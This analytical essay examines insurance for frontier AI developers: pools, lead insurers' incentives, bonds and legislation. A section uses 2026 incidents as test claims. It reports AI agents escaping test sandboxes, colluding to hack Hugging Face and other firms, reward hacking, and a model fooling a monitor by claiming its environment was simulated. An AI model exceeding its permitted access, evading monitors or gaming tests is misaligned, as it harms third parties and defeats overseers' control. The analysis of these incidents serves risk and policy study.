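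Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before any disaster, so victims don't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt. This security is expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. An AI catastrophe would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on the bond and on their other investments at the same time.

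The bond's definition of a disaster could replace some of the judgement that a lead insurer exercises over claims. AI Frontiers discusses three kinds of trigger for a payout. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, is quick but may not match the harm. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but makes each developer less responsible for its own failures. One compromise is to set the money aside when the measurable event occurs and release it when a court confirms liability.

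Investors could read the trigger before buying the bond, so they wouldn't have to accept somebody else's claims decision later. They would still have to trust the price. AI Frontiers proposes an independent index of each developer's safety practices, with safer developers paying lower coupons. Trout and colleagues doubt that a bond market could replace technical assessment, because the developer knows much more than the investors do. A low coupon might mean only that investors had all relied on the same mistaken index.

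### An insurer or a hired evaluator

Some lawmakers want private evaluators to assess frontier developers. The government would license the evaluators, but each developer would choose and pay its own. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. An evaluator that gives a developer a bad report may lose that customer to a more lenient competitor.

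Weil, a law professor and co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would have insurers assess the safety of AI models under a law that requires developers to buy cover. An insurer could hire the same experts as an evaluator, but it would lose money if they missed something. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster demand a safe one, since it might burn them. An AI model may harm people who have never used it, so its buyers may have less reason to demand safety.

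Weil argues that an insurer has reason to price risk accurately, because it pays claims if its price is too low and loses the client if its price is too high. But for rare catastrophes, losing the client comes much sooner than paying a claim. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2bn loss. A careful insurer asks for $60m and strict safety conditions, while a less careful one asks for $40m and few conditions. The careful insurer may lose the client at the next renewal, while the less careful insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

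An insurer that wants to keep its client therefore has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an evaluator. But the insurer has $2bn at risk, far more than an evaluator's fee, so its judgement probably deserves more trust. How much more depends on whether the people who set the price expect to still work at the insurer when a claim arrives.

Weil accepts that the argument fails for the most extreme risks. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, so it has no more at stake in preventing one than a paid auditor does. Policy limits have the same effect even on an insurer that survives. A $2bn policy costs it $2bn whether the disaster causes $3bn of damage or $3tn, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger disaster.

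Weil replies that many of the same precautions help against both moderate and extreme losses. These could include better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring. For the remaining risk, Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of dangers that the premium doesn't reflect. Disclosure would also let followers see why the lead had called a developer safe, unless the lead's reasons depended on secrets.

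Weil expects competition to make insurers price accurately, whereas Trout wants a single insurer that no competitor can undercut. Trout's argument seems stronger for catastrophes, because a competitor's price can be too low and still look correct for decades. But if the single insurer is a mutual, its clients can influence it without threatening to leave, because they own it.

### Developers judging one another

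Trout responds to the worry about ownership by pointing out that no single developer would control the mutual's board. This protects the mutual from one careless member, but not from an interest all the members share. Suppose five members have one vote each. A proposal to make one developer repair its weak security could pass by four votes to one, but a proposal to make everyone test new models for an extra three months could lose by five votes to none, even if it would prevent more accidents.

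The members would still have some reason to be strict with one another. If all five shared losses equally, a $2bn claim against one would cost each of them $400m. A disaster could also turn the public against them all. But they might be too strict. Four developers could demand lengthy tests from the fifth because it was about to release a better model, and claim they were being cautious.

A mutual could let its own staff make decisions about individual developers, and reserve some board seats for outsiders. Reinsurers could insist on approving the safety conditions in return for sharing the risk. Trout and colleagues want to use reinsurers' expertise but don't expect them to supply most of the money, which would limit the reinsurers' influence. Insurers would run a joint underwriting association. This would remove most of the conflict of interest, but the association would also lose much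 of the developers' technical knowledge.

Competition law complicates these proposals, because an agreement on safety conditions can look like an agreement between rivals to hold back their products. In the 2026 article, Trout says the McCarran-Ferguson Act, an American law, already shields insurers from much federal competition law, and wants the government to signal that it won't challenge a mutual. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a legal challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

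The McCarran-Ferguson Act doesn't protect boycotts, so Trout concludes that a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. If insurance were compulsory, a developer refused coverage would have to shut down and would almost certainly call the refusal a boycott. The mutual would need written standards and evidence that it had applied them to everyone. An exemption for insurers also might not cover an agreement about when AI companies may release their products.

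### Losses beyond any limit

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn, and says an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A $2bn policy would cover one eight-thousandth of a $16tn loss. If five developers could each pay $20bn as well, the total would be $102bn, less than 1% of the loss. Making developers share the liability or sell bonds would raise more money, but not nearly enough.

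The objection is even stronger for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or be compensated, so the size of the damages could not affect how careful a developer was. Weil therefore wants courts to respond to near misses with punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. Suppose an AI system causes $50m of damage, and a court finds that the developer's conduct had a 1% chance of causing a $1tn disaster. The court could add $10bn in punitive damages, the expected cost of that disaster.

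Weil's remedy would give developers a reason to avoid extreme risks while courts can still enforce the law. But the court would have to estimate a probability that underwriters find almost impossible to estimate. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, so the remedy could make a pool harder to form. If the pool paid the $10bn, the developer would also lose much of its reason to avoid the next near miss. The pool would probably have to exclude such damages.

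A government backstop could compensate victims after a disaster too big for the pool but small enough for a functioning state to handle. But it could also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a pool pays the first $10bn of a catastrophe and the government pays the rest. A safeguard that would reduce a $100bn disaster to $10bn saves the pool nothing, so the pool has no financial reason to require it. Trout and colleagues describe the American backstop for terrorism insurance as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the insured less careful.

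They reply that governments already rescue people and important industries after disasters, and can't credibly promise to stop. A formal backstop at least lets the government charge for its promise and attach safety requirements. They say the nuclear scheme has earned the American government a modest surplus. But a fair charge for AI would be much harder to set. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help, but says they need considerable work first.

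Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems. An underwriter could not get these results anywhere else. But the pool would then base its prices partly on scores it couldn't check, and its members would be even further removed from the evidence.

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

No bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 appears to require frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance, though a bill in a state legislature could easily have gone unnoticed. The published bills deal with evaluation, reporting and liability.

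The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, would license evaluators for the largest developers, those with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of spending on AI development over three years. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators more to lose than Weil's comparison with rating agencies suggests, if the government can recognise a bad evaluation before a disaster.

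Weil says that connecting the bill's evaluations to insurance would need only an amendment, but it might have to be a fairly large one. The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, it also forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An insurer with $2bn at risk arguably has such an interest, and developers that own a mutual insurer plainly do. These rules are meant to prevent bias from financial stakes, but Weil and Trout want to use such stakes to make evaluations more accurate.

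The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes but does not require insurance. Catastrophes include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1bn of property damage. Victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the model and the harm. If one company built a model and another retrained it, the first might have to pay everything and then try to recover the second's share.

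This would make a pool more useful to developers but harder to run. The bill has no cap on liability. It exempts businesses that merely use a model, but only from claims under the new law, so victims could still sue those businesses for negligence. The definition of a catastrophe also fits badly with per-event insurance limits. Two deaths a week for a year would reach the threshold of 100, and the pool would have to decide whether to treat them as one event or more than fifty.

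California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it doesn't focus on liability and limits penalties to $1m. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 would, unlike the Future of Life Institute's bill, protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophes, including those with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn of property damage. A developer with that protection would have little reason to pay $200m a year for liability insurance.

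## Two 2026 AI incidents treated as test claims

No frontier AI pool has had to decide a claim, but two incidents that developers disclosed in July 2026 can serve as practice. The incidents are real, but the pool, its policy, the claims and the payouts are invented.

The invented policy covers a frontier developer's liability for accidental damage to another organisation's computers or data. The developer pays a $10m deductible for each event. Insurer A leads with a 10% share, and the followers, who hold the other 90%, have agreed to accept A's claims decisions. A can also suspend the cover if it thinks the developer has become unsafe.

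### What happened

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at a second company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into someone's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI found the connection four days later.

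OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

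OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model used credentials from one to get further into a security company. In the third, the model broke into a company's online application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

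*As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, a Reuters report published in Business Standard, says these incidents caused no reported damage. That presumably means no reported financial loss, because the agents took data and, according to Anthropic's later assessment, one model deleted records. The only public cost estimate seems to be in Fortune (2026), where experts put the computing OpenAI used for its investigation at $4m to $15m. A liability policy wouldn't pay for that, because it is OpenAI's own expense.

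### Was the break-in an accident?

The agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately, in the ordinary sense of the word, but OpenAI didn't want them to. Coverage under a liability policy usually depends on what the insured company expected or intended, and a model is neither the company nor one of its employees. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A would therefore probably call the break-in an accident, unless OpenAI's staff knew something like it was likely.

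OpenAI had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff investigated suspicious scanning inside the research network and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the people in charge of the July response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

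These warnings could support OpenAI's claim or defeat it. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a developer's errors-and-omissions cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act, so a victim has to identify something the developer did or failed to do. Ignoring a warning would qualify, and liability insurance exists largely to cover carelessness. But if A decided that staff had expected a break-in and carried on anyway, the loss would no longer be accidental. The published accounts describe people who underestimated a problem rather than foresaw an attack on another company, so A should probably pay.

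Anthropic's claim looks easier, because the company didn't know the internet connection was open. However, one of its models recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. If the policy excluded damage that an AI system intended, A might have grounds to refuse. A developer should reject such an exclusion, since it would remove cover for some of the accidents most worth insuring.

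### Who counts as the attacker?

Hugging Face would probably claim on its own cyber insurance first. Stewarts says that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it, and that few yet contain an AI exclusion that would apply here. Hugging Face's insurer could then try to recover what it paid from OpenAI, and OpenAI would pass that demand to the pool.

The developer would find it harder to claim. According to Stewarts, a developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on somebody else. A policy that covers "system failure" might, but that is difficult to argue once an agent is acting outside the developer's systems. The head of the AI insurer Armilla told Reuters that the hardest cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The Hugging Face case isn't one of these, since the agents used other people's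 login details without permission.

The pool's policy avoids most of this by covering damage from the developer's models without requiring an attacker. But if it also excluded attacks "by the insured", whoever rules on the claim would have to decide whether OpenAI's agents count as OpenAI.

For Anthropic's claim, A would also want to know whether Irregular should pay part of the bill. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible approach to repairs, but publishing it might make it harder for an insurer to recover money from Irregular.

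### Did the developer break a condition?

Suppose the policy contains two safety conditions. The developer must tell A within 72 hours of learning that a model has reached the internet without permission, and must monitor dangerous tests "appropriately".

Whether OpenAI met the 72-hour deadline depends on whose knowledge counts. If any employee's knowledge counts, the 72 hours began in late May, and OpenAI was already weeks late when it discovered the Hugging Face connection on 20 July. If only senior security staff's knowledge counts, it may have been on time. Listing the relevant jobs in the clause could settle this.

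Anthropic would easily have met the reporting deadline because it did not know about the incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A reporting deadline therefore needs a matching duty to look for incidents, because otherwise the developer that notices the least will have the best record.

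A list of job titles would not settle what "appropriately" means. OpenAI had software that read many of its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This makes the omission look serious, but OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight about this incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its staff monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards.

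More monitoring might not have been enough either. When Anthropic tried its new tools on the old incidents, the tools that block actions live caught the incidents reliably. But a tool that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident with the malicious software, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the tool treated this as true. A developer could therefore buy a modern monitor, satisfy the condition and still miss the worst case. One expert might tell A that both companies' monitoring was normal for early 2026, while another might call it negligent, and A would have to choose between them.

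### One event or three?

Suppose each of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure claims $12m, and A accepts all three claims. Anthropic pays the $10m deductible once if the claims count as one event, and three times if they count as three.

| | One event | Three events |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | $36m | $36m |
| Anthropic pays | $10m | $30m |
| The pool pays | $26m | $6m |
| A's 10% of the pool's payment | $2.6m | $0.6m |
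| Followers' 90% | $23.4m | $5.4m |

There is a good case for counting the three incidents as one event and a good case for counting them as three. They share a client, an evaluation partner and a type of misconfiguration, and would probably not have happened if somebody had closed the connection. But they involved three models, three exercises and three unrelated victims. They would probably count as one event under a policy that groups losses by original cause, and as three under a policy that groups them by closeness in time and place.

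The deductible could even apply to each test run separately. Four runs attacked the first organisation, so if each caused $3m of its loss, none of those losses would exceed the deductible. The pool would pay $2m for each of the other two organisations, or $4m in total. This reading seems unnatural, but some policies don't clearly rule it out.

The choice matters most when many victims each have small losses. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If 100 of them claimed $1m each, the pool would pay $90m if it counted the claims as one event and nothing if it counted them as 100. For very large claims, a cap on each event has the opposite effect, and the pool pays more when it counts the claims as separate events, as in the earlier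 example of one flaw hitting five developers.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is probably one event. METR's evidence that hundreds of agents shared information and divided up the work supports grouping the damage at all the companies they reached that week. It is less clear whether the May activity belongs to the same event. Agents had already hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site that month, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says the activity on 26 May came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a link to the July attack. But it also says the model behind that attack was trained while agents were using the earlier message board. If Hugging Face claimed $4m for May and $12m for July, the pool would pay $6m if they were one event or $2m if they were two.

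A's decision on the Anthropic claims affects $20m in payouts, of which A would pay only $2m. A and the followers still want the same answer as long as they share premiums in the same proportions as losses, but that changes if A earns something extra from the developer. Suppose Anthropic pays A a separate $3m a year to manage the policy. Agreeing that there was one event would cost A less than a year's fee and might keep a valuable customer happy. It would cost the followers, who get none of the fee, $18m.

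A could also decide in good faith but too early. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which makes the open connection look like the common cause. Anthropic later found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, though to different degrees. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. This strengthens the argument for three causes, but by then A might have paid $26m. A careful lead would make a provisional payment and keep the right to revisit the number of events.

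### Whether to accept the restart

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller ones were still on hold. Suppose A suspended the cover in July and now has to decide whether to restore it.

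A would need to know why the agents behaved as they did and whether the repairs address that cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish both, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By late August, OpenAI had found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the responsible model, and that the training had rewarded it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack.

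A would also want evidence that the next model behaves better. OpenAI built a simulated version of the July test with tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra, the new model, never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra could still attack such targets at a low rate. If OpenAI had run 300 independent tests, for example, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1%. METR says the July test launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 1%, about 200 of every 20,000 agents would attack something they shouldn't. Models may also behave differently in simulations than on real systems, as Anthropic warns about its own tests.

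Some of the new safeguards are easier to check. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false. A pool could ask for a list of alerts and response times without understanding much about the model. It should keep asking, because a company in a hurry might be tempted to trim the monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

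### What outsiders could see

METR published its findings two days before the restart, but A could not have used them to decide whether to accept the restart. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the planned repairs, which are three of the things A would most want to know. The report would help A more in handling claims, because it describes the order of events and how far the agents cooperated.

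The investigators had good access within those limits. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model or inspect OpenAI's systems directly. Because the records were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

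Anthropic agreed to give METR more time, initially eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. But by 31 August, when it was still planning that review, Anthropic had already resumed its hacking tests and most of its reinforcement learning. A lead insurer that waited for the independent findings would have kept the cover suspended long after the work resumed.

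The followers could read the public reports, which contain far more detail than cyber insurers usually get after a breach. The reports include the dates, the new rules and the test results that OpenAI chose to publish. The followers couldn't see the full records or try the repaired systems. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, the security company that checked its key findings, was among the experts hired to help its lawyers, so legal privilege might keep some of CrowdStrike's work from both A and the followers.

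Later events suggest that caution would have been reasonable. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so A would want to ask about routes that are harder to exploit.

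Three weeks after that restart, METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in a separate pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The findings suggest that A would have been approving defences with gaps that neither it nor OpenAI fully understood. They don't prove that restarting in August was wrong, since the September incident may have had nothing to do with the restarted run.

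### What better wording could settle

The pool could avoid much of the argument over how many events occurred by making the deductible yearly. If Anthropic paid the first $10m of its losses each year, however many events caused them, the pool would owe $26m on the three claims whether A counted one event or three. A yearly limit would do the same for very large losses. The policy would still need a rule for choosing the year, such as the date of the break-in or the date of discovery. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January and was discovered in August, so the two rules could put it under different policies.

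Policy wording could also settle most of the dispute about accidents and attackers. It could say that a model's actions count as accidental unless a named executive knew they were likely to cause damage, and that unauthorised access is covered whether a person or a model gains it. Whoever decides the claim would still need technical help to work out which company's agents were responsible. Hugging Face couldn't tell at first, and OpenAI made the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials.

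Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem with safety conditions. The policy could require live monitoring of every test that runs with reduced safeguards, instead of "appropriate" monitoring, and A could check that the developer had switched it on. But someone with technical knowledge would still have to judge whether the monitoring would detect the next kind of failure.

The same is true of a restart. The policy could suspend cover until an outside evaluator had tested the repairs, and could require the developer to give that evaluator enough access. This would have filled the main gap in the August evidence. It would also make the developer wait, perhaps for months, and the evaluator might finish with a list of failed attacks without knowing how many others remained. A would then have to decide whether that was good enough to put its own money and $2bn of other insurers' money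 back at risk.

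## When co-insurers can accept a judgement they cannot check

If A restores a developer's cover after a restart, its followers could lose money through either bias or error. A might suspect that the repairs are weak but approve them anyway to keep a valuable customer, which would be bias. Or it might believe that the repairs work and be wrong, which would be error. The followers would see the same decision in both cases, but a rule that prevents bias may not prevent error.

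### How existing arrangements compare

Insurers already accept many decisions that they can't check:

| Arrangement | Who decides | That party's own stake | What others can inspect | How others can object | Do errors become visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | The pool's staff | None; the members bear the losses | Members oversee the staff through a board and committees | Through the board, or by leaving the pool | Small faults do, but a wrong estimate of accident risk may not |
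| Shipowners' clubs | The club that insured the ship | The first $10m and roughly 8% of the next $90m | The owner's record, when a ship changes clubs | By arguing that the loss falls outside the pool | Often, because the clubs share claims every year |
| Claims at Lloyd's | The lead, plus a second syndicate on complex claims | Its share of the policy | Experts' reports on complex claims, and other information on request | By forcing a meeting, seeking an exemption or going to arbitration | Often, because similar claims recur |
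| Automatic reinsurance, such as Cortina | The lead reinsurers on each contract | At least 25% between them | Monthly data, which goes to the managing agent | The managing agent can reject the panel of reinsurers | After some years, if losses are frequent |
| Cyber insurance | The insurer sets the terms; the customer's lawyers often decide what investigators write down | The insurer pays the claim; the lawyers pay nothing | Often only a phone briefing | The insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew | Often not, because nobody records them |
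| A frontier AI pool | A lead insurer or the pool's staff | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the developer lets the lead pass on | Whatever the contract allows | Possibly not for decades |

Insurers have relied on ANI's staff for decades, even though the staff have no money at risk, so a large stake for the decision-maker can't be the only reason to accept its decisions. ANI's members can absorb the cost of a mistake because each bears only a small share of any loss. At Lloyd's and in the shipping clubs, insurers also see enough claims to notice when a partner keeps overpaying.

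A frontier AI pool could copy ANI's small shares but not the steady supply of claims. Small shares help each insurer survive a mistake by the lead insurer, but they don't make the mistake less likely, and the people a model might harm need the lead to decide well.

### How large a share keeps a lead honest

Suppose a developer claims $100m and the lead believes the pool owes only $60m. Paying in full would keep the developer as a client, which is worth $6m to the lead in future fees and other business. If the lead has a 10% share of the pool, the $40m overpayment costs it $4m, so it gains $2m overall while the followers lose $36m. With a 25% share, it would lose $10m to keep $6m of business, so it has good reason to refuse.

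The lead insurer profits from overpaying a claim whenever its gain is larger than its share of the excess. Here it gains $6m from a $40m overpayment, so overpaying loses it money only if its share is above 15%.

Safety decisions can require the lead insurer to hold a larger share of the pool's risk. Suppose the lead could order the developer to fix a weakness before releasing a model. The fix would cut the yearly chance of a $2bn loss from 2% to 1% and save the pool $20m a year in expected claims. But the developer would resent the delay and take $5m of yearly business away from the lead. The lead would gain from giving the order only if its part of the $20m saving exceeded $5m, which means it must hold more than 25% of the risk.

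| Lead's share | Lead's result if it overpays by $40m | Lead's result if it gives the safety order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gains $2m | Loses $3m |
| 20% | Loses $2m | Loses $1m |
| 30% | Loses $6m | Gains $1m |

A lead with a 20% share would handle the claim properly but still let the weakness pass. Followers who had seen it bargain hard over claims might wrongly trust it on safety too. In practice, the lead would probably be even more tempted to let the weakness pass, because the $5m loss would fall in this year's accounts, while the benefit is one fewer catastrophe in a century.

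### What the model leaves out

A lead insurer that other insurers catch overpaying claims may find none willing to follow it the next year, which gives it another reason to be honest. It may also have more at risk than its share of the pool. In *Does Bank Scope Improve Monitoring Incentives in Syndicated Lending?*, a study of bank loans, Neuhann and Saidi (2016) argue that a bank with other business tied to a borrower has reason to watch that borrower even if it holds little of the loan. An insurer that covered thousands of businesses using a developer's model would be in a similar position. But it might also be too generous with the developer's claims if the pool's money went to its own customers.

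The model also assumes that the lead is only tempted to pay too much. Suppose the extra $40m is owed, and refusing it would still cost the lead its $6m client. A lead with a 10% share would save only $4m by refusing, so it would pay, but one with a 30% share would save $12m and so has a reason to refuse a valid claim. The followers would save money too, so they would be unlikely to complain. The developer could sue, but accident victims might have to wait years for their money. A large share therefore gives the lead the same interests as the other insurers, which may conflict with those of the developer and the victims.

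The most important omission is that an honest lead can get the risk wrong. Suppose the lead's engineers think the safety order would cut the chance of a $2bn loss by 0.1 percentage points, when the true figure is one point. They would value the order at $2m a year to the whole pool. Giving the order would cost the lead $5m, so it wouldn't do so even if it held 100% of the policy. Such a misjudgement could easily happen with frontier AI.

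### Why a clean record proves little

Followers normally judge a lead insurer by its results. Suppose a good lead keeps one developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, while a poor lead lets it rise to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) with the good lead and about 82% (0.98¹⁰) with the poor one. Both would probably have perfect records, which would give followers little evidence of which lead was better.

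If a follower starts out thinking its lead is equally likely to be good or poor, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the lead is good from 50% to only about 53%. It would need about 216 clean years to be 90% sure. A pool of five such developers would collect evidence five times as fast if their losses were independent, but reaching 90% would still take about 43 years.

A catastrophe would be more informative. If one developer had a catastrophe in the first year, the probability that its lead was poor would rise from 50% to 67%. The followers would probably dismiss the lead, even though there would still be a one in three chance that it was good and had been unlucky.

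Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. An evaluator can run thousands of tests in the time it takes a pool to collect one year of results. But insurers still have no agreed way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these scores.

### What happened when banks relied on a lead

Bank lending offers much better data on this problem because loan defaults, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough to study. In a syndicated loan, several lenders finance one borrower, and a lead arranger negotiates the terms and checks on the borrower for the others. The lead usually starts with a share of the loan, as a lead insurer does with a policy.

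Amir Sufi's influential 2007 study of these loans found that lead lenders keep larger shares when borrowers are risky or when outsiders know little about them, according to Mora (2010), in *Lender Exposure and Effort in the Syndicated Loan Market*. We would expect this if the other lenders insist on the lead keeping a larger stake when they can't check its work, but it doesn't prove that the larger stake makes the lead more careful.

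Comparing defaults across loans can't easily prove it either. If leads keep more of the riskiest loans, large shares could coincide with frequent defaults even if they had prevented some. Mora addressed this problem by using banks' internal limits on how much they will lend to one company, which she estimated from their earlier loans. A bank with a low limit tends to keep a smaller share whatever the quality of the borrower.

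Mora studied 6,204 American loans from 1990 to 2006, in which the lead's share averaged about 28%. An ordinary regression found no significant link between the lead's share and later defaults. Using the lending limits to isolate the effect of the share, Mora estimated that raising it by 18 percentage points cut the borrower's chance of default by about 3 points. That is a large effect, since only about 9% of borrowers in the wider loan data defaulted, but the estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant.

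Mora also asked why a larger share might help. A lead may keep more of the loans it privately knows are good, or it may monitor borrowers more closely because it has more to lose. If monitoring is the explanation, the lead's share should matter more for credit lines, which the lead can restrict when a borrower gets into trouble, than for loans it has already paid out. Mora found a significant effect for credit lines and a smaller, insignificant one for the other loans. A lead insurer can likewise act on what it learns, by suspending cover or adding conditions.

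A larger study, *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2020, revised January 2026), casts doubt on how much the lead's share matters. It used data from American bank supervisors to follow 71,007 loans from 1993 to 2018, whereas earlier studies mostly had data only on the lead's share at the start. In loans meant for investment funds, the lead's average share fell from 47% to 13% within ten days. Leads soon sold practically their whole stake in 48% of these loans, but in only 3% of credit lines.

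The loans that leads sold did no worse than the ones they kept, even among similarly risky loans that the same lead arranged in the same quarter. In one comparison, the sold loans were 1.5 percentage points less likely to run into payment problems, against an average rate of 2.4%. A University of Florida news article (2024) also describes banks that keep watching borrowers closely after selling most of a loan, and calls this puzzling.

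Blickle and colleagues offer several explanations. Leads often keep a credit line to the same borrower, so they still have money at risk. They may also get stuck with a bad loan before they can sell it. And leads lose market share after their loans go bad, so they have a reputation to protect.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mora's clearest result concerns credit lines, which leads rarely sell, and her measure of the lead's share excludes the kind of loan that leads sell most often. Leads also choose which loans to sell, and that choice could hide an effect, as it may have in Mora's ordinary regression. Blickle and colleagues cite research on mortgages that found that lenders who kept less of the risk checked borrowers less carefully.

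Followers also shouldn't assume that a lead has done much checking. Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021), in *Bank monitoring*, found that banks typically asked borrowers for information at least once a month, but only about 20% of loans involved site visits or outside appraisals. Banks monitored more when the lead had stronger incentives.

The loan evidence gives a pool some reason to require the lead to keep a substantial share of the risk, especially where the lead has continuing power over the developer. It gives less reason to rely on the lead's reputation. Banks lose business after bad loans because other lenders can see the defaults, and nearly 1,900 of the 71,007 loans ran into payment problems. In an AI pool, a careless lead might retire before any catastrophe showed the other insurers that it had been careless.

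### Checks on a biased lead

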